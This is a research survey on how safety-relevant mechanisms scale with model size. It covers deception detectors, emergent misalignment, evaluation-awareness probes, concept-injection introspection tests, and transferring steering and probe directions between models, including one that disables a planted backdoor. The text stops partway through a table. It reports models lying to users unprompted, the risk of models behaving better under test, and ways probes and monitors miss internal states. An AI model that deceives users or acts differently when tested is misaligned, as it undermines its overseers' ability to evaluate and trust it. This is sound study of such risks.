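No study appears to have tested spontaneous deception across a full range of model sizes. The closest is Hollinsworth and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. While generating answers to DolusChat questions, these models sometimes misled the user without being instructed to. Such cases made up 271 of the 2,979 deceptive answers from the 8B model and 122 of the 2,928 from the 70B model.

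The researchers compared each deceptive answer with a truthful answer to the same question and measured how often the detector scored the deceptive one higher. For instructed lies, it did so 90% to 100% of the time. The table gives the same measure for spontaneous lies, with 50% being chance.

| Detector training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written by the model itself | 61% | 72% |
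| Answers written by other models | 54% | 53% |

The first row might show improvement with size, but the second shows none. At the decision threshold used, the detector flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies in the 8B model and only 2% in the 70B model.

Many of these lies were subtle, misleading by omission or euphemism, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore don't take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. But the result does show that near-perfect scores on instructed lies can't replace a test on spontaneous ones. Any claim that deception will be easy to read in frontier models extrapolates from instructed lies.

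### Do larger models become deceptive more easily?

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 4B to 671B parameters on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentences about topics such as deception, power and violence.

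Only the 235B version of Qwen3 and the 671B DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned in both training runs. Llama 3.1 70B and the 30B base version of Qwen3 each became misaligned in one. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67, including GPT-4o, which Schreiber and Goldstein put at 200B based on an outside estimate. But size wasn't sufficient, because the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned in only one run.

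Schreiber and Goldstein summarise earlier results, which depend on the training data. After medical fine-tuning, Chua and colleagues found misalignment in about 42% of cases in Qwen3 32B and 0% to 9% in the 8B model. Dickson and colleagues found that misalignment tended to fall with size across models of 1B to 32B, but the trend was not statistically significant.

These experiments measured only outputs, so they don't show whether a deceptive intention is easier to read in the larger models. The trend with size may also partly reflect how much training each model received after learning the coding task. Schreiber and Goldstein trained every model for about 40 steps, and misalignment usually appeared after a model had learned most of the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of it by step 8, whereas Llama 70B had learned 87% by step 28, so DeepSeek-V3.1 trained for many more steps after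 learning most of it.

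## Knowing about tests and about its own states

Developers judge a model's safety largely from tests, assuming it will behave the same way in ordinary use. A model that can tell a test from real use could refuse dangerous requests during the test and comply with them later, which would make it look safer than it is. But a model may have evaluation awareness, meaning internal information that distinguishes tests from real use, without acting on it.

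How a prompt frames a request does affect behaviour. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models the same harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. The figure fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. The models were more careful in both cases, so this isn't evidence that they behave better in tests than in real use. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, including by 30 percentage points in Qwen2 7B, so a test framed that way would make Qwen2 7B look less safe than it is.

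### A proposed power law

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness increases with model size, following a power law. They reported results for 15 chat models with 0.27B to 70B parameters from four families: Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

Their probes came from 203 pairs of contrasting examples, one suggesting a test and the other real use. At each layer, they computed the difference-in-means direction. They then applied this direction to 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half typical of tests and half of real use. A prompt's score was its average projection onto the direction. For each model, they took the layer that separated the two kinds of prompt best and recorded

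s = |AUROC − 0.5|

The paper proposes that s rises as a power of the parameter count, but it gives no exponent and no measure of how well the curve fits. Because s is the distance between a probe's AUROC and 0.5 in either direction, a probe that ranks the prompts backwards, with an AUROC of 0.3, gets the same s as one with an AUROC of 0.7. The measure also can't exceed 0.5, so any rising power law must fail above some size.

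Few of the four families have enough sizes to show a trend with size. Gemma 3 has five, Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 have two each, and GPT-OSS has one. These add up to ten models, and the paper does not name another five in these families. The largest Gemma 3 model, at 27B, was an outlier whose scores followed a different pattern across layers from those of the smaller Gemma 3 models.

Chaudhary and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 32B but left it out of the main analysis. Its scores did not rise with size, and they suspected that Qwen models had seen some evaluation data in training. Leaving Qwen2.5 out makes the law look more general than the evidence supports.

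### Six sizes of Qwen2.5

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied nearly the same method to 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5. It also asked each model directly whether each of the 400 prompts came from a test or from real use.

| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
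| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

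No family here follows a rising power law. Qwen2.5 improves up to 3B, drops at 7B and then partly recovers, while Gemma 2 gets steadily worse. The paper gives no margins of error, but with 200 prompts of each kind, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.75 is about ±0.05 by a standard approximation. The difference between Qwen2.5 14B and 32B is well within sampling error, while the fall in Gemma 2 is too large for sampling error to explain.

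Manek checked whether the models had memorised the test set. Given the first 60% of a question, none of them reproduced much of the rest. The test questions were also harder for every model to predict than similar questions from the same dataset, whereas memorisation would have made them easier. These results weaken the original reason for excluding Qwen, though they can't rule out that the models were trained on more general text about AI testing.

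The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Qwen2.5 is the only family that both tested, and neither found a steady rise in it. Manek's other models were Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, while Chaudhary and colleagues used Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. Manek's results are therefore evidence against a universal law, but they don't rule out a rise within Gemma 3 or Llama 3.1.

Some of the irregularity may come from the probe. The truth probes in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* were trained on far more labels, and their error followed a power law across seven sizes of Qwen2.5, staying within 0.012 of the fitted line for every model. Evaluation awareness was not among the paper's six tasks, so it is unclear whether a better probe would show a smooth trend there too.

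### From late layers to early ones

Manek's main finding is that the best layer tends to move earlier in the network as models get larger. In Qwen2.5, it is almost at the end at 1.5B and 3B, around the middle at 7B, and among the first layers at 14B and 32B. In Gemma 2, it moves from near the end to about a third of the way through. Llama 3.2 shows no such shift, but it has only two sizes, 1B and 3B.

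The earlier study offers some support for this. Chaudhary and colleagues found that the best layer was layer 2 in Qwen2.5 32B, which agrees with Manek's figure, and layer 3 in Gemma 3 27B. Their outlier might therefore be another large model with an early peak.

Manek suggests, cautiously, that small models pick up on surface cues that become separable only after much processing, while large models represent the whole prompt's context more abstractly and make it available early. The numbers allow a much plainer reading. Qwen2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 means the first one, and Manek recorded activations at each layer's input. At the input to the first layer, the vector at each position depends only on the token there, because attention has not yet brought in anything from the rest of the text. Averaging the probe's score over a prompt then amounts to giving every word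 a fixed score and taking the mean. If that is what the best probe in the 14B model does, it sorts prompts by vocabulary and needs no understanding of context. (If the layers were actually numbered from zero, the vectors would have passed through a single layer.)

The location of a peak can also be unstable. If a late layer scores 0.750 and an early one 0.754, changing a few prompts could reverse their order and move the "best layer" from early in the network to late. Manek reports only the peak, and used the same 400 prompts to choose it and to score it.

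Manek built the probe to point from real use towards tests, but treated real use as the positive class when computing the AUROC. Taken literally, an AUROC above 0.5 means that the real-use prompts tended to lie further along the "test" direction than the tests did. Manek warns against interpreting the sign, because the direction comes from activations at a single answer token, while the scores average over the whole prompt. But this mismatch makes it less likely that the probe measures a concept of being tested. Neither study compared its probes with random directions, which might also separate two sets of prompts that differ in wording, and neither intervened to see whether the models use the information.

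### What models report when asked

Manek found that probes usually separated the prompts better than the models' own answers did. Part of the gap arises because the probes were scored by AUROC and the answers by accuracy. If the probe scores follow bell curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to an accuracy of about 72% at the best threshold, which is still far above the 49% of Qwen2.5 1.5B's answers that were correct. Gemma 2 2B did better than its probe, with 77% of its answers correct, while the probe's AUROC of 0.756 corresponds to about 69%. The probe must have missed some information that the model could use.

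Nayan and colleagues asked the same kind of question of 37 open models from 0.5B to 32B, using 500 conversations. Models of 2B or less were near chance. The best model, Qwen3 14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, while people scored 0.819 in an earlier study. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07 to AUROC. Training a base model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17. At that rate, the model would have to be roughly 5 to 270 times larger to gain as much from size. Comparing one company's base model with another's chat model could therefore easily show the wrong trend with size.

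### Recognising a test or a format

Tests tend to look different from ordinary conversation. Many are multiple-choice, for example, so a probe meant to detect tests could learn to recognise the answer options instead. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated a prompt's format from whether it came from a test in experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, by rewriting real users' requests as benchmark questions and collecting conversational prompts from a dialogue test.

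A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary chat, classified 94.5% of the rewritten user requests as tests and none of the conversational test prompts, because it had learned the format. When Devbunova trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and correctly classified all the conversational test prompts. However, those test prompts all came from one dataset, so the new probe may have learned that dataset's style. Neither probe classified any prompt from two well-known sets of harmful requests as a test, although safety researchers use those sets for testing.

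Nayan and colleagues used the same data to test what models report. AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.644 to 0.491 for Llama 3.1 8B, so both had relied on format. The best score of any model was 0.622. Probes that work on one benchmark can also fail on another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used directions from contrasting prompts to predict when a model would output a marker of evaluation awareness. One direction had an AUROC of 0.931 on one benchmark but a median of 0.485 across four.

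Such sensitivity can distort trends with size. In Noël's experiment on Qwen2.5, changing the wording reversed the trend. Evaluation awareness may still have a causal role, even in small models. In experiments mainly on Gemma 3 1B and 4B, Nayan and colleagues changed the results on three tasks by steering several layers along an evaluation direction, while steering along random directions did not change them.

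### Injected concepts in Claude

One proposed remedy for evaluation awareness is to steer the model during a test so that it behaves as if it were in real use. This could fail if the model detects the steering. Whether models can do that is part of the wider question of whether they can introspect, which here means accurately report their own internal states.

A model's description of its own states proves little, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) therefore tests whether a model can report a known state that researchers have put into it. Lindsey computed a vector for a concept such as "bread" by taking the model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told a Claude model that researchers might inject thoughts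 into its activations, added the vector during the conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought.

An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injection, named the right concept, and noticed the injection before mentioning the concept. The order mattered because a model that mentioned the concept first could have inferred the injection from its own output. With the best injection strength, and at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

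Lindsey counts a model's report about its own state as introspection only if the report is correct, depends on that state through a route inside the model, and comes from a representation of the state rather than from a tendency to produce a particular word. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence of such a representation.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in Lindsey's study, performed best at introspection. Among the other seven Claude models, success was not strongly correlated with capability, and Anthropic does not publish their sizes. The base models succeeded no more often than they gave false alarms. These results are therefore weak evidence that introspection grows with size.

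### Llama and Gemma from 1B upwards

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, provide a comparison between known sizes. They first found that the yes-or-no question doesn't work in Llama 3.1 8B. Injecting a concept made "yes" more likely, but it did so equally for questions such as whether people can breathe underwater. The correlation between the two effects was 0.999. (An appendix to the paper treats a nearly identical result as evidence of genuine detection, which is the opposite of what it shows.)

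The researchers therefore used a task in which a general tendency to answer "yes" doesn't help. They gave the model ten sentences, injected a vector into the activations of one, and asked it to identify that sentence. The table gives the model's accuracy before and after training on this task, where guessing gives 10%.

| Llama model | Best setting, untrained | Average of all settings, untrained | Average of all settings, trained |
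|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 15.4% | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| 3B | 100% | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| 8B | 100% | 16.8% | 28.3% |

Introspection appears suddenly between 1B and 3B when each model is scored at its best setting, but the average across settings barely rises above chance. The researchers tried every third layer at four strengths, which makes about 40 settings in each of the larger models. If each setting either works perfectly or leaves the model guessing, these averages correspond to about two successful settings for the 3B model and about three for the 8B model. The researchers used the same strengths for every model instead of scaling them to its activations, so the 1B model may have needed a strength they didn't test.

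The peaks are also less reliable than they look. On an easier version with five sentences and many more concepts, the best settings reached only about 65% at 3B and 88% at 8B. In a separate task, where the model had to pick the more strongly injected of two sentences, the untrained 1B model was right 30% of the time on average, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The design cancels out any preference for one position, so the injections probably influenced its answers, but in the wrong direction.

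After training, the smallest model does best, but the comparison is unfair because the training injected vectors only into layers 0 to 15, while the test covered all layers. Those layers make up the whole of the 1B model but only about half of each larger one. The experiment does show that 1B parameters are enough for the task, so the untrained 1B model's failure can't be due to a lack of capacity.

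In Gemma 4, accuracy at picking the stronger injection of an abstract concept rose from about 85% in the 2B model to 90% at 4B and 95% at 26B, with the best setting for each model. The 26B model uses only about 4B parameters for each token, so it is unclear how to rank it by size.

### Detecting a disturbance without its content

A model can find the altered sentence without identifying what the researchers added. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect a disturbance and then guess its content. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent answers and Llama in 32%, with no false alarms in the control trials. Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and Llama at most 13%.

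The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept, and 75% of Qwen's were "apple". When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often, at least for injections in the middle and later layers. Correct names also came later in its answers than wrong ones. These results suggest that continuing the injection pushes the model towards the right word after it has already reported a disturbance.

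Qwen's reports of injections are not entirely reliable. At one setting where it did well, in 29% of trials it also claimed to feel that it had hands. It detected injections more often than that, so its answers still show some sensitivity to the question.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models detect an injection at all. In some trials they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without editing its activations. Four open models often called this an injection, even when instructed to distinguish the two. The models may be reporting only that something is unusual. Even this would be a problem for a test that relies on secret steering, because a model could become suspicious without knowing what the testers had changed.

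Some of the content survives, however. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a vector for one of nine concepts into the first part of a conversation with a 32B Qwen2.5 model, removed the vector, and then asked the model to pick the concept from a list. Under the best prompt, a late layer carried 1.66 bits of information about the right answer, out of a possible 3.17. They accept Lederman and Mahowald's point that this shows only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them as the result of an injection.

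### Why a model may deny what it detects

By default, the 32B model almost never reported an injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt included an explanation of how a model could access its earlier states, the probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. The signal was strong in layers 58 to 62 of 64 and weakened just before the output.

The same explanation had opposite effects in two larger models. With the explanation, the average of the accuracies on injected and normal trials was 89% in Qwen2.5 72B, compared with 70% in the 32B model. In Llama 3.3 70B, the average was 75% without the explanation and 38% with it. Someone who used a single prompt could conclude that introspection improves or worsens with size, depending on the models and the prompt.

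*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced part of how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. Some features promote the answer "no" by default. An injection activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which together suppress the "no" features and allow the model to report a detection. Blocking the top "no" features from responding to the injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relied mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

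This circuit was absent from the base model, which reported an injection about equally often whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to detect injections appeared during preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training on example conversations alone did not produce it. Refusal also interferes with this ability. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Two sizes in a family could therefore score differently on this test even if they detect injections equally well, because one has learned more firmly to deny having thoughts.

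## Do directions found in small models work in larger ones?

Researchers studying planning, refusal, deception and self-knowledge looked for each mechanism separately at every model size. It would take less work to find a direction once, in a small model, and transfer it to a larger one. If that works, researchers without access to the internals of a closed frontier model could do much of their work on a small model instead.

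In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose a law requiring any developer that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters and would learn both from the same data and from the frontier model through distillation. They estimate that an 8B analog would cost about $93,000, roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

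Upadhyay and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that safety methods developed in small models reliably transfer to much larger ones. Their main evidence is a study led by Narmeen Oozeer, who is also an author of the proposal. They report that a steering vector from a 0.5B model disabled a planted backdoor (bad behaviour set off by a trigger) in 1.5B and 3B models. The trigger worked almost every time without the vector and less than 5% of the time with it. From results like this, they expect a direction found at 1B to work at 70B or even 700B, which is a very long extrapolation. They also argue that capabilities improve smoothly with size, but this doesn't show that the internal directions stay the same. Yin and Steinhardt found that Pythia models of different sizes use different attention heads to learn from examples. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that behaviours unique to frontier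 models might not appear in smaller analogs.

### Mapping one model's activations onto another's

Although residual streams differ in width between sizes, models in one family usually split text into the same tokens. A researcher can therefore run the same text through a small model A and a large model B, pair up their activations at each token, and fit

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

The matrix M and the constant offset b define an affine map. Most studies fit this map on ordinary text, with no labels for refusal or any other concept. If a refusal direction still works after mapping, the two models must represent refusal in corresponding ways.

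A steering direction d is a change in the activations. When A's activations move from h_A to h_A + d, the mapped activations move by

M(h_A + d) + b − (M h_A + b) = Md

The offset cancels, and Md is the direction to add in B.

A probe needs a different calculation, because it turns activations into a score, w·h_A. To apply it to B, the researcher has to estimate A's activations from B's, using a second map fitted in the opposite direction, h_A ≈ R h_B + c. Then

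w·h_A ≈ w·(R h_B + c) = (Rᵀw)·h_B + w·c

The probe for B is therefore Rᵀw. The last term shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect the AUROC.

Suppose that models A and B each represent only two quantities, and B stores the first at ten times A's scale. The direction (1, 1) in A becomes (10, 1) in B for steering, but (0.1, 1) for probing, because probing has to correct for the larger scale. These two directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.2, even though steering with the first and probing with the second have the same results in B as steering and probing with (1, 1) in A.

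Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how well probes and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment transfer between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. These models are similar in size, so the experiment tests the transfer method, not transfer from small models to large ones. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own direction, and did worse than the matching probe in 11 of 12 comparisons.

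That gap is less certain than it looks. AUROC has a ceiling, which hides some of the probes' losses. When Sadeghi and Becker converted AUROC to a measure without a ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79% of their performance and came out ahead in 9 of the 12 comparisons. However, 9 of the 12 were inconclusive under the rules they had set in advance. The maps also explained much less of the variance on the truthfulness and sentiment texts (13% to 47%) than on neutral text (48% to 70%), so poor maps may account for some of the loss in steering.

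Using the wrong formula does far more damage. Probes carried into Gemma with the steering formula performed close to chance. The angle between a carried direction and the target model's own can also mislead, so a carried direction is better judged by its effect. The sentiment directions carried into Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own, but produced about 70% of the effect.

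### From 2B to 9B in Gemma 2

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that an affine map can link the activations of any two models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. They fitted such a map from Gemma 2 2B to 9B on 10 million tokens. A refusal direction from the 2B chat model, once mapped, reduced refusals in the 9B model about as well as the 9B model's own direction did, although each measurement averages only 15 responses.

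They also tried 13 sets of two-choice questions on subjects such as whether the model would accept correction. For each question, they measured the 9B model's preference between the two answers under its own steering vector and under the one carried over from the smaller model. The correlation between these preferences ranged from 0.73 for questions about short-sighted pursuit of reward to 0.98 for questions about the belief that no humans are watching.

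These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The same model answers the same questions in both cases, so its preferences would match perfectly if neither vector did anything. A random vector of the same length would provide a baseline. Bello and colleagues also added the map's offset to every vector they carried over, although the offset should cancel, so all 13 vectors share a component unrelated to their concepts. The refusal result is more convincing because it is a measured change in behaviour.

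In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Chen, Merullo and colleagues tested the maps on general language ability. In model stitching, one model processes the text up to one layer, a map converts its activations, and another model continues from there. They fitted the upward and downward maps together, with a penalty if one failed to undo the other. For Gemma 2, they joined the models about three-quarters of the way through each.

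| Route | Prediction loss | Increase over the finishing model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2B alone | 2.52 | – |
| 9B alone | 2.36 | – |
| Starts in 2B, finishes in 9B | 3.28 | 39% |
| Starts in 9B, finishes in 2B | 2.73 | 8.3% |
| 2B, mapped to 9B and back | 2.53 | under 1% |
| 9B, mapped to 2B and back | 2.66 | 13% |

The 2B model's activations can be mapped into the 9B model's space and back almost unchanged, but doing the reverse loses information that the 9B model depends on, because the 2B model's space is narrower.

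Chen and colleagues then used steering vectors to make the Gemma models answer English prompts in other European languages. Vectors transferred from one model to another worked on average, but for some languages they did about as well as the target model's own vectors, while for others they had almost no effect. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results. In a much smaller pair of models, Pythia 70M and 160M, transferred probes were about as accurate as the larger model's own on eight classification tasks.

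A related experiment on GPT-2 may help explain the uneven results. Chen and colleagues separated features that respond to a sentence's structure, such as the last comma in a list, from those that respond to its meaning, such as food. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. The researchers suggest that larger models use much of their extra width for more specific meanings. Deception and evaluation awareness are matters of meaning, so a map with a good average score may still transfer their features badly.

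*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) transferred steering vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models to the 8B one. It used a map fitted not on activations but on the vectors that each model uses to convert its final activations into tokens. Upadhyay and colleagues cite this work as evidence that token vectors have nearly the same geometry from 1B to 70B. But Lee and colleagues found low similarity for the separate input vectors of the larger Llama models, and for Gemma 2. Maps fitted on activations did work in Gemma 2, so the token-based method may fail in some families where the slower activation-based method succeeds.

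### A direction from 1.7B that works at 235B

In all these experiments, the small model has at least an eighth as many parameters as the large one, far more than the 5% allowed for an analog. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, covered a much larger gap, carrying a direction from Qwen3 1.7B to the 8B, 30B and 235B models. The small model has 0.7% as many parameters as the largest, which is within the proposed range. The Qwen team also distilled the 1.7B model from larger Qwen3 models, much as a developer would distil an analog. (The 30B and 235B models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only about 3B and 22B of their parameters for each token.)

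Vitenko's direction makes a model check its work less. Qwen3 models reason at length before answering, and often interrupt their reasoning with "Wait" to look for mistakes. Vitenko built the direction with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds it from the description. Both were trained on layer 20 of the 1.7B model's 28 layers.

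The starting point was one solution to a geometry problem, with 35 places where the model was about to express doubt. At each place, the tool's description ended with a prediction of what would come next. Vitenko replaced this with a prediction that the solution would simply continue, had the tool rebuild the activation from both versions, and subtracted:

δ = rebuilt(edited description) − rebuilt(original description)

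Scaling each of the 35 differences to length one and then averaging them gives a direction v. Steering adds v at paragraph breaks, with its strength α set relative to the length of the residual stream vector, as in Wu and colleagues' equal-dose method. In the 1.7B model, this shortened answers to school mathematics problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

Vitenko transferred the direction to each larger model using an affine map, fitted on about 46,700 pairs of activations from about 70% of the way through both models. The table gives results for 400 questions from MATH, a standard benchmark, and 128 harder contest problems. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

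| Qwen3 model | Strength α | Tokens saved, MATH | Accuracy change, MATH | Tokens saved, contests | Accuracy change, contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| 235B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The direction shortens answers at every size. Random directions sent through the same maps made the larger models' answers 3.5% to 7.2% longer, so the maps alone can't explain the reductions. For each larger model, Vitenko considered only strengths that passed an accuracy check on practice questions, then chose the one whose reduction came closest to the 1.7B model's. The similar reductions on MATH therefore don't show that the direction is equally powerful in all four models. The 235B model needed twice the strength of the 8B model.

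The carried direction is harder to compare with one found in the larger model itself. In the 8B and 30B models, Vitenko also computed the difference in means between activations before "Wait" and activations before a normal step. This direction saved about 26% in both, less than the carried one. But the two directions come from different methods, and the difference in means was also weaker in the 1.7B model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of carrying a direction between models.

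Vitenko came closer to a like-for-like test by repeating the whole procedure with the larger models' own activations. The resulting directions had cosine similarities of 0.96 (8B) and 0.95 (30B) with the directions carried up from the small model. However, these activations still passed through the 1.7B model's tool, and the same map carried the result back to the larger model. Any part of the larger model's own direction that has no equivalent in the small model would have dropped out. At 235B, Vitenko compared the carried direction only with a random one.

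The losses on contest problems show that the direction suppresses useful checks along with useless ones. The drop in accuracy at 1.7B did not precisely predict the drop in the larger models, so a developer who adopted a direction from an analog would have to measure its side effects again in the full model.

### Reading a larger model with a small model's tool

Steering requires the map between models to preserve only one vector. A tool that describes activations in words requires it to preserve much more. Vitenko tested whether the 1.7B model's tool could also describe activations from the 8B and 30B models. Each activation was mapped into the smaller model's space, put into words, turned back into an activation, and mapped back to the larger model's space. The score is the share of variance recovered, where 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

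On 10,000 passages of web text and chat, the tool scored 0.632 for its own model, 0.334 for the 8B model and 0.386 for the 30B model. Vitenko did not test it on the 235B model.

| How the larger model's activation was estimated | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| From itself, mapped down and up, without words | 0.584 | 0.686 |
| From the 1.7B model's activation on the same text, without words | 0.437 | 0.500 |
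| From itself, through the 1.7B tool's description | 0.334 | 0.386 |
| From the 1.7B model's activation, through the tool's description | 0.318 | 0.374 |

The maps account for about 60% of the loss in the 8B model and about half in the 30B model, and putting the activation into words accounts for the rest. The last two rows are the most worrying for anyone hoping to monitor a large model this way. Giving the tool the larger model's activation improved the score by less than 0.02 over giving it the small model's activation on the same text, so the tool mostly describes what any Qwen3 model would represent on reading that passage.

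Vitenko checked this at about 964 paragraph breaks per model, where the larger model and the 1.7B model had received the same text but were not equally likely to express doubt next. If the tool could read the larger model, its descriptions of the two models should differ in the same way. The correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19 for the 8B model and 0.07 to 0.12 for the 30B model, depending on how Vitenko scored the descriptions. Measuring the mapped activations along direction v, without using descriptions, gave 0.38 for the 8B model and 0.17 for the 30B model. The map therefore preserved some information specific to the larger model, but the descriptions lost most of it.

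### What a map cannot carry

A map from a small model to a larger one can transfer only what the small model represents. The residual stream of Qwen3 8B is twice as wide as that of the 1.7B model, so the transferred directions can span at most half of the larger model's dimensions. Chen and colleagues point out the same limit for sparse autoencoders, which performed much worse when transferred to a larger model than those trained on it.

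The limit on monitoring is stricter. The downward map R compresses 4,096 dimensions into 2,048, so it sends at least 2,048 independent directions to zero. Suppose that only the 8B model represents whether it is being tested, along a direction u with Ru = 0. For any probe w carried up from the small model,

(Rᵀw)·u = w·(Ru) = 0

If Ru is zero, the probe's score stays the same however strongly the larger model represents being tested. In practice, Ru may not be exactly zero, because tests also have a recognisable format that the small model can represent. The probe would then respond to the format and could appear to work.

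A map can also fit well overall but miss a rare concept, because fitting minimises the average error on ordinary text, where deception or awareness of a test may account for very little of the variation. A failed transfer therefore doesn't prove that the larger model lacks the concept.

The part of a larger model's activations that a small model can't predict is a natural place to look for anything new in the larger model. This part is large. Even a nonlinear map from the 1.7B model's activations explained only 47% of the variance in the 8B model's activations and 51% in the 30B model's. Some of the rest may be information that the small model holds in another layer or in a form the maps missed. Both fitting a map and examining what it misses require the larger model's activations. Outside researchers with only a small analog of a frontier model could find a promising direction, but they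 would depend on the developer to transfer it to the frontier model and check that it works there.

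## Can small models forecast what is inside frontier models?

A developer could forecast what a larger model will contain before training it, whereas transferring a direction to that model requires access to its activations. If measurements at 1B, 3B and 8B showed what a planned frontier model would contain, the developer could prepare tests and monitors for it in advance.

### What counts as a forecast

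A forecast here means a prediction about a larger model that researchers commit to before anyone examines that model, with an error range that defines which results would count as a failure. "This mechanism strengthens with scale" doesn't qualify, because it gives no number to check. Nor does a curve fitted to measurements from every size, because the researcher chose the curve after seeing the results.

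A forecast can concern different properties of a mechanism. For evaluation awareness in a 70B model that nobody has examined, it might include:

- Presence: some direction separates tests from real use better than random directions do.
- Strength: a probe for it has an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.95.
- Location: the probe works best in the last fifth of the layers.
- Behavioural effect: suppressing the direction makes the model comply with 2 to 6 percentage points more harmful requests.

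A forecast can be right about one of these and wrong about the rest. Whether a mechanism is present is the easiest to forecast if small models already have it, and the hardest if they don't, because measurements that are all zero give no trend to extrapolate.

No one appears to have published a forecast of this kind for a safety-relevant mechanism. The nearest substitute is to take published results for a set of model sizes, set aside the largest model's result, and extrapolate from the smaller ones. The two extrapolations below illustrate this and do not appear in the original papers.

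### Evaluation awareness in Qwen2.5 32B

A least-squares line through Manek's AUROCs for evaluation awareness in the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, against the logarithm of size, is

AUROC ≈ 0.752 + 0.110 log₁₀(N)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling adds about 0.03. The table extends this line to 32B and does the same for two other quantities that Manek measured.

| Property of Qwen2.5 32B | Predicted from 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B | Measured |
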